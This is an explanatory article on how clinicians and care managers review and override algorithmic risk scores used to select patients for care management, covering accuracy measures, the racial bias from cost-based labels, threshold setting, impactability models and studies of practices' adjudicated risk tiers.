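# Human review and override of AI risk scores in care management

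## How a risk score leads to an offer of care management

Care management is extra support for patients with complex health needs. A care manager, usually a nurse or social worker, assesses the patient, writes a care plan, makes follow-up calls and coordinates the work of doctors, pharmacies and social services. Few health systems can offer this to every patient who might use it, so many health systems and insurers run a predictive model on patient records to decide who is offered it first. The model gives each person a risk score, which is a probability or rank for an outcome such as a hospital admission, and the people with the highest scores are first in line. Staff can intervene before an offer is made. A nurse can remove a patient from the list, a doctor can add one, and the organisation can switch the model off.

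Care management has no single standardised definition, only common elements such as managing moves between hospital and home, according to an article from the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP). The *Care Management Issue Brief*, which the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) published in 2015, distinguishes care management from case management, which tends to centre on a disease and which insurers tend to run. Job titles don't always match this distinction. Several outpatient programmes call their nurses case managers although they do a care manager's work; that title better fits people who arrange hospital discharges or work for an insurer.

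### Why places are scarce

Staff time limits how many patients can be offered care management. NACHC's *Identifying candidates for care management* (2023), a training document for community health centres, tells staff to be mindful of where they deploy "an expensive resource like a care manager". *Impactability Modeling for Reducing Medicare Accountable Care Organization Payments and Hospital Events* (Smith, Yu and colleagues, 2022) describes two programmes at UW Health, a large health system in Wisconsin. In the older programme, each care manager had primary responsibility for 20 to 25 patients and contacted them three times a month. In the newer one, each nurse had 75 patients and contacted them monthly. *Managing high-risk patients* (Kodner, 2015) reports 180 to 220 patients per care manager at Massachusetts General Hospital, of whom about 75 at any time were in the top priority group.

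The way practices are paid adds to the shortage. According to AHRQ, the usual American system of paying a fee for each service generally did not pay practices for coordination, though Medicare, the public insurance for older and disabled people, added a billing code for it in 2015. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) reports that programmes in Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, typically target 3% to 5% of members. In *Risk prediction tools in multiple long-term conditions management* (Arakelyan, Anand and colleagues, 2026), one Scottish general practitioner said that predictions are just another burden for practices with no capacity to respond.

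### Who takes part

The treating clinician is the doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant responsible for the patient's medical care. The care manager is the patient's regular contact. In NACHC's *Action Guide Care Management* (2023), the care manager has a panel of high-risk patients and is often a registered nurse. A senior doctor, the medical director, oversees the programme. At Massachusetts General, the medical director was a practising internist who led weekly case reviews and handled relations with the physician practices.

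An analytics team inside the health system builds or installs the model, feeds it data and produces the lists. A vendor may supply the model instead, and sometimes the care team too. Waymark, the company in the study by Sheth and colleagues, supplied both to clinics of the Providence health system in Washington State. Insurers paid for the service out of the savings from fewer emergency visits and admissions. All but one of the study's authors work for Waymark and hold stock options, which is a conflict of interest. An insurer can also run its own programme, with its own model and case managers, alongside any care management the patient's clinic provides.

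### One patient's path

Ruth is an invented patient, aged 74, who has heart failure and diabetes. Her clinic belongs to a health system that scores its patients every month. Her path to care management has nine steps, and each is an intervention point, where a person can change, stop or add to what the model's output would otherwise cause.

| Step | Who can intervene | What that person can change |
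|---|---|---|
| Data | Treating clinician, analytics team | Correct a wrong or missing diagnosis; exclude groups whose scores mislead |
| Score | Analytics team, vendor | What the model predicts, how often it runs, whether it runs |
| Threshold | Programme leaders, insurer | How high a score puts a patient on the list |
| List | Treating clinician | Add a patient by referral |
| Human review | Care manager, treating clinician | Keep or remove a patient, or change the tier |
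| Outreach | Care manager | Who calls, in what order, how many times |
| Enrolment | Patient | Accept or decline |
| Care plan | Care manager with treating clinician | Goals, and how much attention the patient gets |
| Discharge from the programme | Care manager, medical director | When support ends and the place becomes free |

Ruth's data come from insurance claims and her electronic health record. If she has recently changed insurer, or has put off seeing specialists because of the cost, they contain little information about her and her score may be too low. *Targeting patients for multimorbid care management interventions* (Shadmi and Freund, 2013) makes this point about people with poor access to care generally. Scores can also be high for reasons a care manager can do little about. *Development of a primary care-based complex care management intervention* (Freund, Wensing and colleagues,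 2010) describes a planned German programme whose designers excluded patients on dialysis or in active cancer treatment because those treatments alone produced extreme scores.

Suppose the model gives Ruth a 16% risk. At UW Health, the score estimated a patient's chance of admission or death within six months, and anything above 13% counted as high, so Ruth would go on the list there. Organisations choose which outcome to predict and where to set the cut-off long before anyone looks at Ruth. The cut-off often depends heavily on capacity. Waymark's teams targeted the top 30% of patients because that was as many as they could handle. *Pharmacoinformatics-enabled Interventions Improved Care Coordination and Identified Pharmacy-Related Safety Issues* describes an insurer's programme for Medicare members that based its threshold on members' risk, their potential benefit and care manager capacity.

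If Ruth's score had been lower, her doctor could still have referred her. UW Health planned for 20% of patients in its newer programme to come through primary care referrals. Shadmi and Freund recommend using both referrals and risk models because they have different weaknesses. Doctors know things about their patients that aren't in any database, but they may overlook people they rarely see or favour those who engage readily. Models identify patients at higher risk, but these patients are also less likely to respond to preventive care.

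Next, a person reviews the list. At UW Health, nurses or social workers screened each candidate with an assessment tool. Ruth's reviewer might find that she has moved away, needs end-of-life care rather than a care manager, or has a daughter who already does everything a care manager would do. Reviewers can disagree with a tool about most of the patients it flags. In the Arakelyan interviews, a GP checked 40 patients whom a frailty index had marked as severely frail and judged that about eight were. Some programmes give reviewers less discretion. Waymark's staff received a ranked list each month, with instructions to concentrate on the top 30%, and for the study they did not know which of two algorithms had ranked it.

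Someone then has to reach the patient, and many patients drop out at this point without anyone deciding that they should. At the Mayo Clinic, nurses in a home-monitoring programme phone eligible patients within two business days of hospital discharge and record "no contact" after two failed attempts, according to *Development and implementation of a nurse-based remote patient monitoring program*. Waymark's teams completed at least one encounter with 2,845 of 9,266 patients (31%), while Massachusetts General enrolled 88% of its original pool. The populations differ too much for a direct comparison, but Massachusetts General also worked hard to reach patients. It first gave outreach to an outside health-coaching company, but patients were confused and suspicious, so after two months it handed the job to its own care managers, who followed up letters with calls and meetings in doctors' offices.

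Ruth can still decline care management. In the randomised trial *Care Coordination and Hospitalization in Older Adults*, staff tried to contact 201 people and reached 148. Of the 96 who completed a survey, 45 reported problems with the coordination of their care, and nine of those accepted care management. The most common reason for refusing was that they already coordinated their own care. In the control group, 17 people received the offer after a hospital stay or a doctor's referral, and all 17 accepted. The numbers are small, and people just out of hospital may need more help, but who makes the offer and when probably has a large effect on whether people accept.

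Once a patient accepts care management, their risk score matters less. UW Health's care managers completed a full assessment within 30 days and agreed goals with the patient within 60. At Massachusetts General, a score based on cost and diagnosis helped narrow 15,230 Medicare patients to a pool of 2,619. The care manager then assigned each enrolled patient to one of three priority groups, which determined how much of the care manager's time the patient got. Care managers chose the group using clinical judgement, in consultation with the primary care doctor, and did not use the model.

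Support ends when the care manager and Ruth have met her goals, or when she leaves or dies. Patients at UW Health stayed an average of 160 days in the older programme and 200 in the newer one. The model keeps scoring Ruth every month, so it can flag her again, and a reviewer then has to decide whether a second round would help.

### Four ways to depart from the model

An override is a person's decision to depart from the model's output for one patient. It can go upward, as when Ruth's doctor refers her despite a low score, or downward, as when a nurse removes her despite a high one. Adjudication is the routine review of computed scores by someone with the power to change a patient's tier. Many adjudications end in agreement with the model, so the number of overrides alone is a poor measure of how much review took place.

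Escalation moves a case to someone with more authority or clinical responsibility. A care manager who finds Ruth breathless on the phone calls her doctor, and one who cannot decide whether she belongs in the programme asks the medical director. Neither act changes the score. Suspension stops the use of the model for everybody, or for a whole clinic or group of patients, so it needs an organisational decision. A nurse who distrusts the scores can keep overriding them one at a time, but this does not suspend the model.

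### A hospital alert runs on a different clock

Hospitals use similar models to warn that a patient on a ward is getting worse. These alerts usually go to a rapid response system, which *Incorporating a real-time automatic alerting system based on electronic medical records* divides into an afferent limb that detects trouble and an efferent limb, the doctors and nurses who respond. They aim to reach the patient before collapse or cardiac arrest. Even hourly readings can be too slow. *Effectiveness of Remote Patient Monitoring Equipped With an Early Warning System* reports that continuous monitoring identified more deteriorating patients than intermittent checks did. Only 38 of the 905 patients in that study deteriorated, so a system that catches nearly all such cases will tend to raise many false alarms.

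Ruth's care manager can read her chart, call her doctor and wait until Thursday to decide. A ward nurse has only minutes, often with other patients waiting, and if the nurse wrongly dismisses a warning, the patient can be harmed before anyone else looks. In care management, wrongly overriding a score downward causes harm more slowly, and the harm is harder to see because nobody is alerted when a patient doesn't get a phone call.

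*Two Singapore public healthcare AI applications for national screening programs* describes a programme that uses a model to identify inpatients likely to return to hospital repeatedly. The model would predict better near the end of the stay, when more test results are available, but the clinical team insisted on running it within 24 hours of admission because staff needed the rest of the stay to talk to the patient and prepare.

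### How often the model is right

Anyone who reviews scores needs to know how often the model errs and in which direction. In an invented population of 10,000 patients, 1,000 will go into hospital next year. The model flags 500 people, and 170 of them are among the 1,000.

| | Hospital admission | No admission | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 170 | 330 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 830 | 8,670 | 9,500 |
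| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, here 170 of 500, or 34%. About one in three patients on the care manager's list will be admitted, compared with one in ten if she picked names at random. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flagged, here 170 of 1,000, or 17%. Because only 500 patients can be flagged, even a perfect model's sensitivity could not exceed 50%.

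Accuracy is the share of all patients, flagged or not, whom the model classified correctly. Here it is (170 + 8,670) / 10,000, or 88.4%. A rule that flags nobody would have a higher accuracy, 90%, because it correctly classifies all 9,000 people who stay out of hospital, but it would find none of the people who are admitted. Accuracy gives every patient the same weight, and 8,670 of the model's 8,840 correct classifications are people who were rightly not flagged. Accuracy is therefore high even though the model missed 830 people who were admitted.

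Real models show the same pattern. Patel, Baum and Basu (2024), all at Waymark, tested models on 10 million Medicaid patients in *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost*. About 10.6% of patients had the outcome, an emergency visit or admission that better primary care might have prevented. A standard model had an accuracy of 89.3% and a sensitivity of 3.4%. The best model raised sensitivity to 11.3%, while accuracy changed by about one percentage point. So the 92% accuracy that Sheth and colleagues cite for their risk score means little without the score's sensitivity and the frequency of the outcome.

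Calibration is the agreement between predicted risk and the observed rate, and the table alone does not show it. The model was well calibrated for its 500 flagged patients if it gave them an average risk of 34%, the rate observed. If it gave them an average of 60%, it overstated their risk, even if it ranked them in the right order. That error would push extra patients over the cut-off at UW Health, which used a fixed probability, but would not matter to a programme that takes the top 500 names.

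The 330 flagged patients who stay out of hospital are not all mistakes. Some may need the help anyway, and some may avoid an admission because a care manager stepped in. If reviewers correctly removed 200 of them and kept all 170 patients who would be admitted, PPV would rise from 34% to 57%, but sensitivity would stay at 17%. Reviewing the list can't find the 830 admitted patients who weren't flagged. Someone has to look below the threshold, or a doctor has to refer them.

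## Decisions made before any patient is scored

The people who set up a risk score choose which outcome to predict, where to set the cut-off and which groups to leave out. These choices affect every patient, including those who never appear on the high-risk list. A nurse who later reviews the list can change what happens to one patient at a time.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

A model's label is the outcome that developers train it to predict. A care management programme aims to find people who need help, but no database has a field for need, so developers have to choose an outcome that the data do contain. Many choose next year's medical cost because insurers already have good records of costs, sicker people usually cost more, and programmes are supposed to save money.

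*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed what can go wrong when cost is used as the label. The researchers obtained the scores, input data and label of a commercial algorithm in use at a large academic hospital, which outsiders can rarely do. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical cost in the coming year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its care management programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who received information about each patient and considered whether the programme would help.

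Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same risk score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients, a difference of 26.3%. At the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes and more severe kidney disease and anaemia.

The algorithm predicted cost well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But the scores were badly calibrated for illness, and a more accurate cost model would not have fixed this, because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but insurance doesn't give people transport or time off work, and the paper cites evidence that distrust and doctors' biases also reduce the care Black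 patients get. The pattern of spending differed too, with less spent on specialists and inpatient surgery for Black patients and more on emergency visits and dialysis.

To estimate the size of the problem, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The result shows how much the choice of label could matter, but no programme could run this swap, because it relies on illnesses recorded during the year that the model is trying to predict.

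### Three labels, one set of patients

The researchers then trained three models of their own on the hospital's data, changing only the label. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model, using data held out from training.

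| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A team comparing these models only on predictive performance could reasonably have chosen any of them. The model trained on chronic conditions captured almost as much avoidable cost as the one trained on total cost, but the share of Black patients in its highest-scoring group was nearly twice as large.

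Avoidable cost looks like a better label than total cost, even for an organisation that mainly wants to save money. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management works mostly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and it tends to increase spending on primary care and help at home. A model of total cost gives the same weight to a planned operation as to an emergency that a phone call might have prevented. However, avoidable cost only counts care that patients received, so someone who should go to the hospital but stays away generates none.

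### How much the doctors corrected

The hospital did not rely on scores alone, so doctors could correct some of this, and Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether they did. They compared the patients who enrolled, 1.3% of the sample, with groups of the same size selected by four simulated rules. Two of the rules kept the real enrolment rate within each percentile of the risk score (a "bin") and changed only which patients in the bin were enrolled. The other two did not use the bins. In the table, "sickest" means having the most chronic conditions as predicted by the researchers' own model.

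| How patients were chosen | Black patients | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| At random within each bin | 18.3% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Sickest within each bin | 26.9% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Sickest overall | 29.2% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

Actual enrolment was very close to a random draw. The paper concludes that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% has a p-value of 0.83, so the correction may be due to chance. The enrolled patients were also no sicker than a random draw from their bins.

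Reviewers could have raised the share of Black patients enrolled without taking any more patients from lower-scoring bins. If they had chosen the sickest patients within each bin, the group would have been 26.9% Black, close to the 29.2% that would result from selecting on predicted illness alone.

Doctors in the study were not asked why they chose as they did, but their workflow suggests several reasons. A doctor sees her own patients one at a time, and the disparity is visible only when someone compares many patients with the same score. If she has a Black patient with five chronic conditions at the 90th percentile, the screen doesn't show that White patients at that percentile tend to have fewer conditions. Vendors were also unlikely to tell her. Ross (2020), investigating for the health news site STAT, found that none of the developers of the most widely used products warned users about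 racial disparities.

The hospital also asked doctors whether the programme would help a patient, which is different from asking who is sickest, and doctors often consider things other than illness when they select patients. Finally, the referral threshold was so low that more than 40% of patients were referred to their doctors for consideration. At that rate, a doctor with 1,000 patients would have over 400 to consider and would enrol about 13. Few doctors would review each of those patients carefully.

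Another explanation is that enrolment also depended on administrative factors unrelated to doctors' judgement, including which practice the patient attended, whether she lived in a nursing home and whether her insurance had been continuous. The simulations left out many of these factors, along with human ones, because the researchers could not observe them. A doctor might have recommended a very sick patient whom an eligibility rule then excluded. Enrolled patients accounted for 2.9% of costs, against 4.4% for a random draw from the same bins, which may reflect such exclusions. "Automatic" identification also did not guarantee a place, since roughly 3% of patients were above the automatic threshold but only 1.3% enrolled. The study is therefore strong evidence that the whole process of review and enrolment corrected little at this hospital, but weaker evidence about how well individual doctors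 judge.

### The vendor's response

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same problem. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the company then kept the same data and predictors but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

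That is a far larger correction than the doctors' review achieved, and no reviewer had to do anything differently. However, the researchers measured bias in terms of chronic conditions, and the new label was partly a measure of health, so some improvement by that measure was to be expected. The result doesn't show that patients' health improved. The paper describes an unpaid collaboration to build the change into a future version of the product.

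Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identifies the product as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group. In October 2019, New York's financial services and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, asking it to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. The company publicly defended the cost model as "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The model did predict cost well, and the researchers attributed its bias to the fact that it was designed to predict cost.

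Optum also called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. It argued that the cost model was one of many elements in selecting patients and that the most important was "the doctor's expertise". That reasonably describes how the product was meant to work, but the study had tested this safeguard at one hospital, and the result was 19.2% against 18.3%.

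Ross counted at least half a dozen other common products that predicted cost in a similar way to Optum's, and described one case in which a White patient's score was four times that of a Black patient who was about equally ill. Some vendors later began checking for bias, including Milliman (2020), which tested its own risk models against the definition in the *Science* paper. A health system buying any of these products can ask what label the model predicts before asking how accurate it is.

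### Patients the programme leaves out

Programmes also remove patients from consideration by rule, and a reviewer may never learn about them. *Implementing a Hybrid Approach to Select Patients for Care Management* (Vogeli et al., 2016) gives a rare count of these patients. In 2013, Partners HealthCare, a large Massachusetts health system, used Impact Pro scores, diagnoses and patterns of hospital use to pick 7,651 of its 63,629 traditional Medicare patients. It had reviewed 2,605 of them the year before. An administrative check removed 1,267 of the other 5,046, about a quarter, before any doctor saw the list. These patients had died, moved away, changed to a different type of Medicare plan, lived in long-term care or had no Partners primary care clinician.

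Most of these exclusions are sensible, since a clinic can't coordinate the care of someone who has moved. Others assume that the patient will get support elsewhere. The Waymark study by Sheth and colleagues left out people in long-term care or hospice and people with both Medicare and Medicaid, because they could often get care management from another source. Patients who are eligible for another programme may not be enrolled in it, so somebody should check from time to time whether the excluded patients are getting that support.

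Gaps in the data exclude people less visibly. Vogeli and colleagues note that claims data often omit treatment for substance use and HIV, and in some states mental health care, partly for privacy reasons. A patient whose main problem is addiction can then get a fairly low risk score. Claims also arrive late, so a list may include people who no longer need help and miss people who have just begun to need it.

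### Setting the threshold

The simplest way to set a threshold is to count the available places and fill them from the top of the ranking. Community Care of North Carolina, which supported primary care practices for the state's Medicaid programme, had more than 1.6 million members and could give intensive care management to fewer than 1% of them at a time. A threshold set this way depends on staffing. If a care manager resigns, the threshold rises, and patients just below the new threshold miss out even though their health has not changed.

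Capacity sets only the maximum number of patients a programme can enrol. To decide how many are worth enrolling, the programme has to compare the cost of enrolment with the expected benefit.

Take an invented programme that costs $1,000 per patient and prevents 15% of the admissions that would otherwise happen. An admission costs $15,000. For a patient whose risk of admission is *p*, the expected saving is:

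*p* × 0.15 × $15,000 = *p* × $2,250

The programme breaks even when the expected saving from enrolling a patient equals the $1,000 cost, so the break-even risk is 1,000 / 2,250, or 44%. Below that risk, enrolling a patient costs more than it saves on average.

Enrolling Ruth, the invented patient with a 16% risk, would save the programme $360 and cost it $1,000. Enrolling all 500 flagged patients on the invented list, 34% of whom would otherwise be admitted, would cost $500,000 and prevent about 25 admissions, worth roughly $380,000. The programme might have room for 500 people when only 200 of them have a risk above 44%, the break-even point. If saving money is its only aim, it should enrol only those 200. If 800 people are above 44%, the programme can enrol only as many as it has room for.

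The break-even risk depends heavily on the share of admissions the programme prevents, set here at 15%. If the share were 30%, the break-even risk would fall to 22%. At 5%, it would be 133%, so no patient's risk could be high enough to justify the cost. The share prevented is also the number programmes know least about. Sheth and colleagues point out that randomised trials of care management have found everything from large reductions in hospital use to no effect.

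The calculation also leaves out anything that isn't on the hospital's bill. Ruth would prefer not to be admitted, whoever pays. If the organisation valued a prevented admission at $25,000 to reflect this, the break-even risk would be 27%. Setting the threshold therefore means deciding how much patients' wellbeing is worth relative to savings. People who are accountable for that decision should make it, rather than an analyst choosing a round number.

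### Predicting who will benefit

The break-even formula assumed that the programme prevents the same share of admissions for every patient. Suppose one patient has a 60% risk of admission but is so ill that care management would prevent only 5% of such admissions. Another has a 30% risk, mostly because she can't afford her medicines, and care management would prevent 30%. The expected saving is $450 for the first patient and $1,350 for the second, but a risk model ranks the first patient higher.

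Impactability is the predicted benefit to a patient from a particular programme. Smith and colleagues trace the term "impactability modeling" to earlier work by Lewis and stress that the prediction concerns one intervention and one outcome. A model built for a programme of weekly nurse visits may therefore be of little use in predicting who would benefit from a monthly phone call.

The difficulty is that nobody can observe the benefit directly. A patient either gets care management or doesn't, so there is no record of what would have happened otherwise. DuBard and Jackson (2018), in *Active Redesign of a Medicaid Care Management Strategy*, describe how Community Care of North Carolina estimated it:

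1. They took 14,839 patients from 2010 whom care managers had not approached, and fitted a model that predicted each patient's spending over the next six months from age, illnesses, medicines, earlier hospital use and other data.
2. They applied this model to 23,455 patients who had received care management in 2011 and 2012. This gave an expected cost for each of them without the programme.
3. They subtracted actual cost from expected cost. If a patient's expected cost was $2,400 a month and the actual cost was $1,900, the estimated saving was $500 a month.
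4. They fitted a second model that predicted this saving from what was known about the patient beforehand. Its output is the Impactability Score, in dollars per month.

The organisation prioritised patients with a score above 200, meaning an expected saving of at least $1,200 over six months before the cost of the programme. In May 2017, about 12,900 of 1.75 million Medicaid members (0.7%) scored that high, roughly the number its staff could support. Because the score is in dollars, a local team can compare it with its own costs and move the threshold, for example where care managers have to drive long distances.

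High risk and high impactability were quite different. Of 337 members with diabetes who were on dialysis, only 38 reached the threshold for high impactability. The best predictors were gaps in taking regular medicines, emergency visits, and spending that the patient's illnesses did not explain. High scorers were still sick, though. Members scoring 500 or more cost an average of $5,824 a month, compared with $316 for those scoring below 200.

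DuBard and Jackson then compared ways of choosing 5,000 patients. Over six months, estimated savings were $5,922 per patient for those with the highest Impactability Scores, $2,748 for those with the most emergency visits and $2,178 for those with the most hospital stays, though the last result was not statistically significant. Choosing patients by Medicare's standard risk score saved an estimated $1,650, only slightly more than the $1,470 saved by choosing at random from people with a recent preventable emergency visit or hospital stay.

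These figures probably make the Impactability Score look better than it is. Nobody assigned patients at random, and the comparison group came from an earlier period. The two researchers, who worked for the organisation, argue that any remaining bias should be similar for every method of selection, so the comparison between methods still holds. But they picked the top 5,000 from the same patients whose savings they had used to build the score. A model nearly always looks better on the data used to build it, and only the Impactability Score had this advantage.

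Sheth and colleagues tested ranking by predicted benefit on new patients. Both groups of clinics started with the 30% of patients at highest risk. One group kept ranking them by risk, and the other changed to ranking them by predicted benefit. In the clinics that changed, only 20.4% of the patients in the top third by risk were also in the top third by benefit. Two doctors who reviewed the rankings found that the benefit model favoured patients with newer diagnoses, fewer conditions, missed medicines and insurance problems such as a refused prescription. Clinics using it had 92.4 fewer emergency visits and admissions per 1,000 member-months than the expected 187.5.

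It would be remarkable if reordering a list halved hospital use, and the authors' ties to Waymark are not the only reason for doubt. The company and the clinics chose who would switch to the new ranking, partly based on who was ready. Only 31% of patients had any contact with a care manager, and the estimated reduction among them was 208.4 visits per 1,000 member-months. If the whole effect came through those patients, the reduction across the full group should have been about 64, not 92.4, so something besides the new ranking may have lowered hospital use at those clinics. Ranking by benefit is still sensible, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

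Scoring patients by impactability does not remove the problem of choosing a label, either. Community Care of North Carolina predicted savings, but a patient who has been getting too little care may need a care manager to help her get more. Her costs would then rise, which would count as a failure in the model. Black members made up 37% of low scorers and 38% of high scorers, but this is only partly reassuring because it does not compare people who were equally ill. Waymark's model predicted reductions in hospital visits rather than in spending, which avoids part of the problem with predicting savings.

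A programme that ranks patients by expected benefit also has to tell its reviewers that it does. Otherwise, a nurse who believes the list is ordered by how sick patients are will see a woman with one new diagnosis ranked far above a man on dialysis, conclude that the model has made a mistake, and override the ranking.

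## Clinicians and care managers changing individual risk scores

A nurse or doctor who moves a patient to a different risk tier may have information that the model lacks, but may also be wrong. Comprehensive Primary Care Plus (CPC+), a Medicare programme that began in 2017, assumed that these changes improve selection overall. It paid primary care practices a fee for care management and expected them to sort all their patients by risk, first with an algorithm and then with the care team's judgement.

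### Medicare's two-step method

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which ran CPC+, described the second step slightly differently in two documents. The *CPC+ Change Package* (2017) says it "adds information that the clinical team has about the patient". The *CPC+ Care Delivery Requirements Crosswalk* (2019) lists the formal requirement, which was to consider "the care team's perception of risk" and change patients' tiers where necessary. Practices in Track 2, which had more requirements, had to use both steps from their first year. Track 1 practices could stratify patients however they liked in the first year but had to use both steps in the second. For 2019, CMS stopped requiring the two steps and asked only that practices stratify all their patients.

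In a 2018 guide, CMS said staff should consider things like a patient's social needs, health literacy and family support, because the algorithm could use only structured data, such as diagnoses and claims. Some practices used standard questionnaires for this, and others relied on what the team already knew. CMS said that algorithms alone often miss patients who might benefit from care management, up to 20% of them according to a case study it cited. It also said that the team's judgement increases both sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without the outcome whom the model correctly leaves unflagged).

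CMS also told practices to offer care management to patients whom the team believed to be both at high risk and "amenable to outreach". A nurse might therefore lower a patient's tier because he has refused every previous offer of help, even if he is very likely to be admitted to hospital. If researchers then assess how well she predicted admissions, that change would count against her although she was following the instructions.

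### Six practices in Oregon

In *Primary care practices' ability to predict future risk of expenditures and hospitalization*, Dorr, Ross and colleagues (2021) tested how well practices' own risk tiers predicted what happened to patients. They compared the tiers with Hierarchical Condition Categories (HCC), the standard score that Medicare uses to adjust payments for how sick patients are. The researchers calculated HCC scores from age, sex and diagnosis codes in the practices' own records, so the scores used no data that the practices lacked. They also set the HCC cut-offs so that both methods flagged about the same number of patients.

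The researchers approached 150 practices. Staff at 37 of them answered a survey, 12 practices agreed to share data, and six, all in Oregon, had usable data. Four of the six adjudicated an algorithm's output, one relied on its doctors' intuition alone, and one used an algorithm alone. Together, the six practices had stratified 40,342 patients.

The two methods each put roughly 6,770 patients in their highest tier, but only 2,613 (39%) were on both lists. (The paper describes 6,771 as the number flagged by either method, but its other counts fit only if each method flagged that many.) The practices' high-risk patients had fewer of the chronic illnesses that HCC counts, so staff evidently gave weight to other things.

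Reliable outcome data were available for only 3,381 patients, all on Medicare and some also on Medicaid. The table shows how well each method identified which of them were hospitalized in the following year.

| Practice's method | Practices | Patients | Sensitivity, practice | Sensitivity, HCC | PPV, practice | PPV, HCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm with adjudication | 4 | 2,088 | 36% | 44% | 30% | 37% |
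| Intuition alone | 1 | 359 | 13% | 30% | 15% | 34% |
| Algorithm alone | 1 | 934 | 10% | 16% | 16% | 27% |

The adjudicating practices predicted much better than the practice that used intuition, but worse than HCC except for frequent emergency visits. There their sensitivity was slightly higher (40% against 37%), a difference that could be due to chance. Dorr and colleagues conclude that adjudication improved prediction.

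The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The intuition and algorithm-only results each come from a single practice, so anything unusual about that practice could explain its results. The practices volunteered and were not randomly assigned a method.

The practices' lists also differed in length. Dividing sensitivity by PPV gives the number of patients flagged for each patient hospitalized, which was about 1.2 in the adjudicating practices, 0.9 in the intuition practice and 0.6 in the algorithm-only practice. A longer list includes more of the patients who are hospitalized, regardless of how people choose the names. That's why the sensitivity of HCC, whose lists matched the practices' in length, also varied so much between the three groups.

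A fairer test compares each group with HCC on the same patients. The adjudicating practices found 82% as many of the admitted patients as HCC did, the algorithm-only practice 63%, and the intuition practice 43%. Adjudication still comes first by this ratio, but the algorithm-only practice was closest in absolute terms, 6 percentage points behind HCC compared with about 8 for the adjudicating practices. The result is not strong, because which group comes first depends on whether the comparison uses ratios or differences.

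The study's biggest gap is that it compared the finished lists with HCC rather than with the list each practice's algorithm produced before anyone reviewed it. The four practices might have started with good lists and made them slightly worse.

The study may understate how well the practices predicted hospital admissions. They had to give care management to most of the patients in their top tier, and if this kept some of them out of hospital, correct predictions would have been counted as wrong. To explain the whole difference in PPV between 30% and 37%, care management would have had to prevent admission for about one in five of the flagged patients who would otherwise have been admitted. The real figure would have to be higher, because many of these patients were also on the HCC list and preventing their admissions would have lowered its PPV too. That is possible, but these ordinary practices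 would have had to be unusually good at care management.

CMS had told CPC+ practices not to base risk stratification on the HCC scores it sent them, because the scores covered only Medicare patients and were intended for payment. This was sensible advice, since a practice needs a method that covers all its patients. But for Medicare patients, HCC scores would probably have been a better first step than the methods many practices built themselves.

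### Confidence in the scores

Staff tend to trust a process more when people are involved in it. *Perceptions of Risk Stratification Workflows in Primary Care* (Ross, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 100 people at 37 practices. Care managers and care coordinators were the largest group of respondents. About 83% of respondents said that people reviewed the risk scores or assigned them. Dorr and colleagues later recruited their six practices from this survey.

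Staff rated their risk stratification on a scale from 1 to 9. The average was 4.9 where a computer did it alone, about 5.6 where people reviewed the computer's scores, and 6.5 where people used only their own judgement. Human judgement alone, which staff rated highest, did worst against HCC in Dorr's study. Care managers and care coordinators were slightly more confident in the process than doctors, averaging 6.2 compared with 5.9.

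Dorr and colleagues found that practices with more confidence in their own method did not predict better. For hospital admissions, sensitivity was 11 percentage points lower than HCC's in practices with a high opinion of their method and 9 points lower in those with a low opinion. For high spending, the gaps were 18 and 9 points. The researchers suggest that staff who doubt their scores may work harder to improve them. Six practices are too few to conclude that doubt improves accuracy, and the paper splits them three and three in one place and four and two in another. But the result doesn't support the idea that a team can judge the accuracy of its list by how confident it feels about it.

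Uneven feedback is probably part of the problem. A doctor is likely to remember a patient she added to the list who was in hospital a month later. She won't know how many of the patients she removed also went into hospital unless someone keeps a record and shows it to her.

Staff confidence in the list still has some practical value, because staff who don't believe in a list may not call the people on it. Dorr and colleagues say their earlier work found that a human touch was important for getting practices to take up risk stratification. An organisation could reasonably keep the review step for this reason even if it didn't make the list more accurate, as long as it didn't make it much worse.

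### Doctors and software choosing separately

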